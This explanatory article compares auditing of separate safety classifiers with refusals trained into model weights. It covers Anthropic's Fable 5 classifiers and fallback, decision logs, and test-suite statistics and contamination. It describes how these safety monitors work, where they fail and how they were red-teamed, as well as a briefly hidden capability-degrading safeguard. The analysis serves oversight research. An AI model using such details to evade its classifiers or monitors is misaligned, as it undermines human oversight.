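# Auditing and versioning of separate safety classifiers compared with safety trained into model weights

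## Two places to enforce a safety rule, and what it means to audit them

Companies that offer large language models to the public forbid some uses, such as getting help to make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. A company can enforce such a rule in two places. It can train the model to refuse requests that break the rule, or run a second model that judges each exchange and can stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, do both.

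The main model is the large model that answers the user. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Trained-in safety means the refusals and other safe behaviour that training builds into those weights. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a request, an answer or both, and judges whether they break a rule. Both are normally based on a written policy that states what the company does and does not allow.

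Auditing enforcement means finding out which component made a decision, how often it is wrong, what it allows and blocks, and which version was running, and letting someone outside the company confirm the answers. Some researchers and developers think a separate classifier makes this easier. Others argue that the classifier is as hard to understand as the model it monitors.

### One request through the system

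Suppose a programmer opens the Claude app and asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for memory errors in an old C library. The system card for the release, Anthropic's document on the model's safety and abilities, describes two stages of cybersecurity checks. The first uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text and needs little enough computation to screen all traffic. It outputs a score that is higher when the input is more likely to break a rule. If the probe flags the exchange, a more powerful classifier, itself a language model, examines it, and the two results together determine the verdict.

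Designs of this kind compare a score with a threshold and act when the score is above it. The system can act without refusing. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in a process called fallback, and the user sees a notice naming the model that handled it. When developers call Fable 5 from their own software, the system by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason with a structured category, but developers can turn fallback on. At launch, Anthropic put fallback at under 5% of sessions and said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests.

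If the classifiers let the request through, the programmer may still get no help, because Fable 5 also learned in training to decline some things. A refusal in Fable 5's own words comes from its weights. A switch to Opus 4.8 comes from the classifiers. (Opus 4.8 may then refuse as well, out of its own training, which muddles the picture for anyone who looks only at the final answer.)

### How each component learns its rule

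After its first round of training, a language model has broad abilities but no built-in safety. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual ways of adding it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and training adjusts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. In a variant of this method, an AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about them before answering.

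All these methods change the weights that the model uses for everything else. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say this entangles safety with the general ability to follow instructions. To change one refusal, a developer has to retrain and redeploy the whole model, which may also change other behaviour.

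A classifier learns the narrower task of labelling text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method that Anthropic's later systems build on. The method starts from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, which describes the values it trains Claude towards.) In the paper's chemical-weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category, so that every example comes with a label. The researchers translate and paraphrase these to produce more examples, add simulated attacks and a pool of ordinary harmless text, and fine-tune a language model to predict the labels.

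One of their classifiers watches the answer while the main model is still producing it. Take an answer made of tokens (word fragments) $t_1$ to $t_T$, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. After each token $T'$ the classifier estimates $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$, the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful, given what has appeared so far. Training minimises

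$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by $\lambda$, and it stabilises training. The second is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. In use, the estimate is the score, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold.

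The written policy affects the classifier only through the labels $y$ and does not itself appear in that formula. Much of the later disagreement stems from this.

### One model under two names

It is usually hard to tell from outside where the main model ends and the classifiers begin. Anthropic's June 2026 release is an unusually clear case because the company released two versions of one model. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic kept this pairing for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again described separate safeguards for the public version.

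In one test that asks for working exploits of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. It reported no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, saying that the classifiers fire consistently across all these tests and leave Fable 5 performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so the classifiers account for the whole gap between them on these tasks. Classifiers for different subjects can also be removed separately. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry classifiers and leave the cybersecurity ones running.

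Fable 5's safety also comes from its weights. Anthropic tested both versions of the model on a standard set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5, with no deployment safeguards, gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with its classifiers switched on, did so 96.94% of the time, and the error margins overlap. For most forbidden requests, the weights seem to provide nearly all the protection, while the classifiers are useful in a few high-risk domains.

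The separation is not perfect either, because the probe reads the main model's internal activity and is therefore specific to that model. When Anthropic set up a public contest to attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it could reuse the larger classifier but had to retrain the probe.

### The argument for the classifier

The case for preferring the classifier as a place to inspect has five premises, and different people have argued for different ones.

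1. An inspector can tell a classifier's verdict apart from the main model's own refusal, and the system can log it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that when a classifier standing in front of a model blocks a request, its fixed message replaces the model's answer, so that no single refusal can come from both. That makes a decision record possible: a log entry that says which component decided what, under which version and threshold.

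2. An inspector can measure its errors. The tool is a held-out test suite, labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for measurement. It yields the recall, which is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The Frontier Model Forum argues that testing safeguards one at a time locates the weaknesses of a particular component more precisely. A developer can even try out a classifier on live traffic without letting it act, which is how *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) arrived at a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer Anthropic system. (A flag rate counts right and wrong flags together, so it is not yet an error rate.)

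3. The line is a number that someone can read and move. The Forum lists adjustable thresholds among the practical attractions of classifiers and probes. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes placing its line on purpose so that the classifiers also catch requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

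4. A developer can identify, replace and re-run each version of the classifier by itself. Krishna and colleagues, who work at Apple, give independent development and rapid updates as the main advantage of a separate classifier, and Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 within weeks of launch. For an inspector the useful thing is a pinned version, one that stays available unchanged under a fixed name, because it allows a second look at an old decision.

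5. An outsider can check all this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original safeguards and the revised ones. Both were judging the strength of the safeguards, which is only part of what an audit would cover.

Moving a safety rule from the weights into a classifier makes its enforcement easier to inspect if each premise holds for classifiers and is less true of trained-in safety. The second condition is not obvious for every premise. Errors in trained-in safety can also be measured, as the harmless-response rate of 97.09% was for a main model with its classifiers off. The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless says the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well such training has worked. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety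 in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes both approaches as hard to update, because trained-in safety can't be changed without retraining and existing classifiers' boundaries stay fixed once they are in service.

### The objection

The main objection is that all five premises are true but don't amount to understanding. A classifier is also a learned model. Its decision boundary, the line between the inputs it flags and the inputs it passes, was learned from examples during training, not written down by anyone.

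If the request from the programmer with the C library triggered fallback, the decision record would show that the classifier flagged it, along with the score and the classifier version. The test suite would show how often the classifier flags harmless requests. Raising the threshold would let this request through, along with others that scored about the same, but wouldn't change how the classifier scores requests. Rerunning the pinned version would reproduce the score without explaining it. An outside auditor could repeat every step and would know only as much as the company does. None of these steps would show why the classifier wrongly flagged this request, or which untested requests it would also wrongly flag.

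OpenAI uses traditional classifiers but has criticised them, writing that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns an approximation of the policy from thousands of labelled examples, by finding what the unsafe ones have in common. Sharma and colleagues had claimed that a reader can interpret their classifiers' intended behaviour by examining the categories of the constitution. That is true, but the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wanted the classifier to do, which may differ from what it does.

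How serious the objection is depends on what the inspector needs to find out. An inspector can largely establish that a rule was in force on a given day, and that the company did not quietly loosen it, without knowing why any one input scored as it did. But the inspector does need to know why inputs score as they do to handle the programmer's complaint, or to predict how the classifier will treat a kind of request that no test suite contains.

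Several groups have tried to build classifiers that give reasons. *RealGuard* (2026) groups Llama Guard and WildGuard, two openly available classifiers, with those that predict a safety label directly, and adds a separate component that generates a short explanation on demand. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had designed such a system with explainability as a core feature. That claim looks too strong, because OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the written policy as an input each time it is used and shows its reasoning along with its verdict. But OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer who wants reasons may have to accept more errors.

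Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) argue in *AUDITPLAN* that external classifiers "move the safety rationale outside the generator" and leave the main model as hard to audit as it was. A classifier may block a prompt that the model would have answered safely, or pass one that it goes on to answer badly, and auditors cannot explain either case from the classifier's log. They propose training the main model to write a short structured plan before each answer, naming the threat it has identified, the action it will take and the constraints on the answer. The system logs the plan but hides it from the user, and a simple program can check whether the answer matches it. If this works at scale, separate classifiers will no longer be the only way to get a log of safety decisions. However, the plan is still the output of a learned model, and checking that it matches the answer does not show why the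 model chose that threat label.

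## Recording which component made a decision

To check a classifier's verdict later, an inspector needs a record of seven things: the input or a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the text), the version of the classifier, the version of the written policy it was based on, the score, the threshold, the action the system took, and the time. A score of 0.7 means little without knowing whether the threshold that day was 0.6 or 0.8. Interpreting the threshold in turn requires the classifier version, because a retrained classifier may score the same text differently.

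Some systems need a longer record. For Fable 5's two-stage cybersecurity check, a complete entry would include the probe's score and version, plus the larger classifier's score and version whenever it ran. For a classifier that scores an answer token by token, it is useful to record where in the answer the score crossed the threshold.

None of this is hard to produce, because logging mostly means saving numbers that the system already needs in order to act.

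A trained-in refusal leaves a much smaller record than a separate classifier's decision. The main model generates "I can't help with that" one token at a time, like any other text, and no step compares a rule-breaking score with a threshold. The only records are the conversation, the model's name and the settings it ran with. The written policy was one of many influences on the weights during training, so no policy version is attached to an individual answer. The refusal may include a reason, but the model generated that too, and it may not be what caused the refusal. Counting these refusals also takes judgement, because someone has to read the answers and decide which ones decline, and many answers help with only part of a request.

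### Counting the two kinds of refusal separately

Most published safety tests don't separate a classifier's blocks from the main model's refusals. To measure how much this hides, Zhang and colleagues placed one classifier, WildGuard, in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent each model harmful requests from a standard benchmark in two formats, using 100 prompts for each combination of model, format and setting.

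They searched the stored answers for exact matches with the classifier's fixed blocking message, which gave the classifier's count, $b$. A language model then judged which of the other answers were refusals, which gave the main model's count, $r$. The classifier's share of all refusals is

$$\text{share} = \frac{b}{b + r}$$

The first count involves no judgement. The second does, though a repeat of the judging came out within one point of the original.

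The three settings differed only in the text the classifier received. When it received a placeholder containing none of the request, it blocked nothing and every refusal came from the main model, so the classifier's share of refusals was 0%. When it received the same text as the main model, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts and the main model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier's share was between 41% and 45%. When it received a plainer statement of the request than any classifier in service would get, it blocked 98, the main model refused about one, and the classifier's share was 99%. The researchers registered their predictions before testing them on 20 new combinations, and the predictions held.

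A normal results table would describe all three settings in the same words, because researchers usually measure safety at the end of the pipeline, as the proportion of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. A refusal from any component improves that number, and a paper about a classifier then credits the total to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested one classifier that could read the whole input and another that could read only part of it. The two systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 prompts, but the first classifier produced 99 of its system's refusals and the second produced none.

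The experimenters can separate the counts by going through their stored answers again, without collecting new data. That is good evidence for the first premise, at least for whoever runs the system.

Splitting refusals by component shows which component refused, but not what would have happened without the classifier. The main model never saw the prompts that the classifier blocked, and it might have refused many of them itself. When the classifier read the same text as the model, it blocked 28% to 30% of prompts, yet the proportion of harmful answers was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than for the same models with no classifier. Judging by those figures, a good part of the blocked prompts would not have led to harmful answers anyway. Even a complete decision record cannot show this, so someone has to run the system again with the classifier switched off.

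### What a customer can see on Fable 5

Zhang and colleagues could match the fixed message because they had set up the classifier themselves, but a customer of a commercial service can examine only what the company sends back.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. With fallback on, the response also identifies the model that answered, marks where one model's output ends and another's begins, and lists every attempt.

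| Entry | Refusal in the main model's own words | Classifier block, as the customer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Input or hash | The conversation, if someone kept it | The customer's own copy |
| Deciding component | Has to be inferred from the text | Usually a category, sometimes blank |
| Version | Name of the main model | Name of the main model; none for the classifier |
| Policy version | None for the individual answer | Not in the response |
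| Score | None | Not in the response |
| Threshold | None | Not in the response |
| Action | A reader has to judge | Refusal, or a switch to a named model |
| Time | The customer's own clock | The customer's own clock |

Anthropic may well log the missing entries internally, but their absence from the response still matters. The classifier version is probably the most serious omission. According to a help page, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own platform and apps on 6 August 2026, with several other cloud platforms to follow. Until those platforms received the update, customers on different platforms could send the same question to the same named model and have different versions of the classifier applied, without being able to tell from the responses.

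The category in the response names a policy area rather than a specific classifier, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers that the response reports which classifier declined. Fable 5 runs an older blocking classifier for chemical and biological weapons alongside the new one for biology and chemistry, so a customer who receives "bio" presumably can't tell which of them fired. Sometimes the category is blank, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value. The stop reason alone doesn't identify a classifier either, because the main model's own refusals can come back under the same stop reason as classifier blocks, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in the launch guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

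### Two studies of the same safeguard

Two research teams used this interface in the summer of 2026 and came away with very different pictures of Fable 5.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested twelve coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, to see how agents cope with corporate security restrictions. Safety classifiers were a side issue, but the researchers requested fallback to Opus 4.8 on every call to Fable 5, and a gateway between the agent and Anthropic logged which model served each request. Of 801 trials, Fable 5 served 72.4% from start to finish, Opus 4.8 served 12.9%, and the rest, about one in seven, used both. Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of all requests. The agent did not notice the switch when it happened.

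That last percentage doesn't measure how often the classifiers fired. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's system sends later requests straight to the fallback model without trying Fable 5 first, so one verdict early in a long task can account for many requests. The later responses carry no switch marker because no model declined those turns. An inspector who opens one of them has to go back through the conversation to find the decision that caused the fallback.

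For the same benchmark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back. Davidovich and colleagues found at least one answer from Opus 4.8 in 27.6% of their trials. The two groups used different agent software, so the difference may not be due to the classifiers. However, both groups had a record of which model answered, so their results are comparable in that respect.

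The second team, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), evaluated medical knowledge in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They put about 6,800 questions from eight benchmarks to Fable 5 and logged 1,945 refusals. On one benchmark of rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while Opus 4.8 refused none. Anthropic had described a fallback to Opus 4.8, so the researchers checked the field that identifies the responding model. It listed Fable 5 for all 1,945 refusals. They concluded that refusals did not route to a fallback model, and presented this as a departure from Anthropic's account.

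The difference probably arose because the biomedical team did not request fallback. Bricken and colleagues state that no account-wide setting turns fallback on, so every call has to request it. The coding team requested it each time, whereas the biomedical team called the programming interface directly and mentions no fallback setting. If the biomedical team left fallback off, a refusal should carry Fable 5's name according to the documentation, and both studies observed the same safeguard behaving as described.

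Okonkwo and colleagues also wanted to know which component had refused, but said they could not determine this from outside. They reasoned that either the biology classifier was blocking ordinary medical questions far beyond its stated purpose, or Anthropic was using a safeguard it had not described. Of 305 refusals on one set of specialist exam questions, 266 were empty and 39 contained a good deal of clinical reasoning before the cut. This fits a classifier that can stop an answer before it begins or partway through, but the category would have been much better evidence and would probably have settled most of the question. The team's list of what it logged for each call includes the text, model name, stop reason, token counts and any error, but not the category, which Anthropic had documented on launch day.

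The fallback setting also affects which model a benchmark score measures. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 would have answered most of those rare-disease cases, and a researcher who noted only the requested model would have credited the answers to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues warn developers about this error and recommend a field in the usage record, which exists mainly for billing, as the reliable evidence of which model answered. Some testing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, now automatically records which model served each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* page explains.

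Anthropic has also added the policy category to the switch marker since launch. In the format that Bricken and colleagues showed in June, the marker named the two models without giving the category, so a developer with fallback on could see that a classifier had fired but not which policy area was involved.

Fixed messages also helped Davidovich and colleagues with other companies' models. In 98 trials, across five of their twelve agents, a message from Anthropic or OpenAI showed that a safeguard had intervened. The messages had five distinct wordings, which the researchers could use to sort the trials. In some trials, a safeguard intervened and a model also refused. On one task about proteins, Opus 4.8 was already serving every request as the fallback, and the trial ended in a refusal because Opus 4.8 declined the same content. Without the gateway's log, that would have looked like a refusal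 by Fable 5.

### A safeguard that users could not see

In this way, customers learn only what the company chooses to reveal. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic had made one safeguard invisible to users.

The safeguard covered requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. According to the original system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Fable 5 would still answer these requests rather than fall back to another model, but the safeguard would make it less effective, and the user would not see the intervention. The card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the request before the main model reads it. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the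 model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Both reasons would justify a visible block equally well. Secrecy presumably also appealed to Anthropic because a competitor would not know when to rephrase a request or move to another product.

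The disclosure appeared on page 13 of the system card and drew fierce criticism, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, which quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert ("appalling") and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House ("shockingly hostile"). Critics worried particularly about academic research. They were concerned partly about trust, since people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't. They also saw a practical problem, because a researcher whose request triggered the safeguard would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as Fable 5's best effort, and no field in the response would have shown the mistake.

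Anthropic reversed course on 10 June. In a statement to WIRED, which Willison reproduced, it apologised and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It told Fortune that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. The system card's changelog lists the replacement under 11 June. The revised card no longer fully describes the original safeguard, but a short passage on the model's welfare confirms that it "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Development of competing models is now one of the five categories that can be assigned to a refusal.

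Anthropic gave a figure for the share of traffic the hidden safeguard would affect, so it could evidently identify those requests. It could have logged each one with a score and a version, but the user would still have had no evidence that a safeguard had acted. A separate component lets the company that operates it record decisions, but anyone else gets the record only if the company shares it or an outside auditor has access to it.

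If Anthropic had instead trained Fable 5 to do poor work on these requests, users would still have seen ordinary-looking answers. But Anthropic would have had no separate trigger to log, and would have had to estimate from the answers how often this happened.

### What it costs to keep the record

A log detailed enough for inspection also records what people asked, and some of that is medical, commercially secret or embarrassing. Nearly all of the privacy problem comes from one of the seven entries, the input. Scores, thresholds and version names reveal little by themselves.

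Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to a developer guide on longform.social. It does not offer zero-retention agreements for these models, though such agreements are available for some other services. The guide also says that Anthropic uses the retained data only for safety, not for training. A business whose own contracts require zero retention therefore cannot use either model.

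Storing a hash instead of the text reveals less private information. Anthropic already does this when routing a conversation to its fallback model. It stores only a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that served it, and keeps them for about an hour. A decision record could work the same way. If the programmer with the C library complained about a wrong flag, the company could ask for the original request, compute its hash and find the matching entry with its score and threshold.

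But a hash only confirms a text that somebody can still produce. Changing one character gives a different hash. Nobody can judge from a hash whether a flag was right, and re-running the decision requires the full input. For short or predictable requests a plain hash may not even protect privacy, because anyone who holds the log can hash likely guesses and look for a match. (Mixing in a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.)

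Separate classifiers have an advantage over trained-in safety because their records remain useful after the text is deleted. An inspector can still calculate how often each version flagged something and how many scores fell just above the threshold. A trained-in refusal leaves almost nothing to inspect once the conversation around it is deleted, so a company that relies on the weights has to keep more of its users' words to learn as much about its own enforcement.

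Customers could also keep the sensitive text themselves, while the company keeps only the hash and the verdict. Neither could then reconstruct a disputed decision without the other. The gateway in the coding-agent study was a small step in this direction, since it gave the researchers their own log of which model served each request, without having to ask Anthropic. Splitting the record this way seems reasonable for honest customers with confidential data. It works badly against misuse, because a customer trying to build a weapon would have a strong motive to delete the text, and the company could no longer search old conversations for harmful requests that its classifiers had missed.

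It also requires customers to know in advance which fields they will need. If Anthropic deletes its copy after 30 days, a research team that did not save the category with each refusal may be unable to recover it.

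## What a held-out test suite shows about a classifier

A safety classifier's recall and false positive rate are easy to measure. Each example in the held-out test suite produces one score, and a short program compares the resulting verdict with the label. Nobody has to read or interpret an answer, so a tester can run thousands of examples with little effort.

Some openly available classifiers, which developers often call guard models, write their verdicts as text, which testers must then turn into labels. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them and needed a program to do this. Two of them wrote an ordinary answer to the prompt instead of a verdict in 11% and 14% of cases.

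A tester can measure the main model's refusals too, but this takes more work, because the model's answers vary from run to run and a judge has to grade them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for one small model, a single answer per prompt agreed with the majority of 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. The judge can also make errors. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest judge model they tried gave a low-severity or passing grade to 44% of the failures that a much stronger model had rated as serious.

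### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a classifier flags every one of $n$ harmful examples. Its true miss rate $p$ may still be above zero, because the suite may simply not contain the inputs it misses. If the examples are independent draws from the population of interest, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

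Testing 300 examples without a miss supports the claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and 3,000 supports under 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which nobody suffered a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends also asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. The largest of the eight public suites it covers has 2,100 items, enough to bound the failure rate at about 0.14%. A system that fails on one harmful input in a thousand would pass every prompt in a popular 520-prompt suite 59% of the time. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 independent examples. At that point, Kaur argues, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking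 for bigger benchmarks. The analysis concerns harmful answers from main models, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier's misses.

False positives are much easier to bound, because harmless text is plentiful. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so even the flag rate on unlabelled traffic is informative. The newer Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so its false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. The flag rate doesn't bound recall in the same way, because it doesn't count the harmful requests that the classifier missed. An inspector may therefore have very good evidence about false positives but weak evidence about missed harmful requests.

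The 3/n bound also assumes independent examples. Take a suite of 3,000 harmful prompts made from 120 originals, each in 25 wordings. A classifier that catches the original will probably catch most of the rewordings, so they add less information than their number suggests. The standard correction gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings per original and $\rho$ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $m = 25$ and a mild $\rho$ of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 880 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If the wordings always succeed or fail together, the suite is worth 120 prompts and the bound is 2.5%. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but clustering always weakens a clean result.)

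Developers of classifiers trained from a constitution produce examples in bulk by rewording and translating existing ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on an open classifier of this type, describes a dataset of about 1.26 million examples across 2,940 subcategories and 46 languages. A test set held out from such a dataset can contain a very large number of examples but cover far fewer independent cases.

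### Training on the test

Published comparisons of guard models usually report a single number called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 when a classifier makes no mistakes and 0 when it catches nothing harmful. It gives no credit for correctly passing harmless examples, so it depends heavily on the mix of examples. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tests a Polish-language classifier on a benchmark where 97% of the prompts concern crime, one of five categories. A program that answered "crime" to every prompt would score 0.910.

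Any of these measures can be worthless if the test examples were also in the training data (contamination). Before reporting results, Górski and colleagues searched their training data for the text of every benchmark they planned to use, and found 899 of the 900 items in one called PL-Guard. Someone had added its test set to the training pool as an ordinary source. On PL-Guard, their classifier had an F1 of 0.997 and flagged 1% of the safe text. On four benchmarks from which they had removed any overlap with the training data, its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67.

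Górski and colleagues discarded their classifier's PL-Guard result after a search found a previously unnoticed overlap between PL-Guard and the classifier's training data. PL-Guard's careful labelling had made it a good test, but also attractive as training data. Checking for overlap requires access to the training data, so they could not repeat the check for the other developers' classifiers in their comparison.

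Without that access, a tester has to infer contamination from a fall in performance on new material. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop.

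The mix of examples might explain some of the drop in accuracy, though. Harmful prompts made up 93% of the new set and only 62% of the public one, so a classifier that lets most prompts through would be less accurate on the new set even if it caught harmful prompts equally well in both. Young's published totals are detailed enough to check this. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 29% and 36% of those in the new one, so it was worse at detecting them in the new set. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell 26 points, but it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of that drop comes from the mix.

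Even a real decline doesn't prove contamination. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult and says the gap could come from a difference in style rather than memorised test items.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.0 on 50 examples that partly overlapped with public data, but 0.0 on 200 examples that the researchers considered new to it. They took this as evidence of memorisation, though their paper also presents a competing detector.

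It seems more likely that ProtectAI's detector failed because it was built for a different task. It looks for prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in a document or web page to take control of a model. The 200 examples came from JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran what appears to be the same detector on a much larger collection, and it caught 0% of harmful requests there too. The detector could therefore score zero on the new examples without having memorised any of the old ones.

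F1 also exaggerates the contrast. On a set that is half harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. The detector in the *GuardNet* paper scored 0.714 on the same 200 examples while wrongly flagging 53% of the harmless ones. Reporting recall and false positive rate separately would have made both weaknesses obvious.

### When the test differs from real use

A test suite that shares no examples with the training data can still overstate how well a classifier handles new data if both come from the same datasets. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text, and measured them by AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). On held-out examples from the same datasets, a probe reached an AUC of 0.997. When Fomin left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912.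 Accuracy on individual left-out datasets was between 1 and 25 points lower than on the ordinary held-out test.

One likely reason is that 11 of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A probe could do well by learning what company emails look like, since every company email in the collection was harmless. Fomin showed that a text's source dataset can be identified from the main model's internal activity, but removing the suspicious features barely changed the results, so the cause remains uncertain. Either way, a suite drawn from the same sources as the training data overstates performance on text from other sources.

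The format of the test cases matters as well, because guard models mostly learn from single prompts and answers, while a coding agent produces long logs of commands and results. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) further trained a small guard model on 1,000 cases presented in several formats, including conversations and agent logs. Its F1 hardly changed on standard prompt-and-answer benchmarks, but rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. The standard benchmarks did not show how differently the original and retrained models behaved elsewhere. If the programmer with the C library had been working through a coding agent, a test suite of chat messages would have provided little information about the chance of a false flag.

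Public suites don't resemble ordinary chat traffic either. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within each set were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is partly intentional, because the suites are meant to imitate misuse. No large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist, so it is unknown whether the suites resemble real misuse.

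The proportion of harmful requests is another difference, and a large one. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a harmful share of $\pi$, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A classifier that catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% on a test suite that is half harmful. On traffic that is 1% harmful, the same classifier's precision is 15%, so most of the inputs it flags are harmless.

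Górski and colleagues discuss a small version of Qwen3Guard, which had an F1 of 0.766 on a Polish test set that was 44% harmful. Another team measured its precision at 11.4% on live Polish traffic, where only a few percent of requests were harmful. Both figures can be correct because F1 and precision depend on the share of harmful requests. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on it in this way, which is a good reason for an inspector to insist on them.

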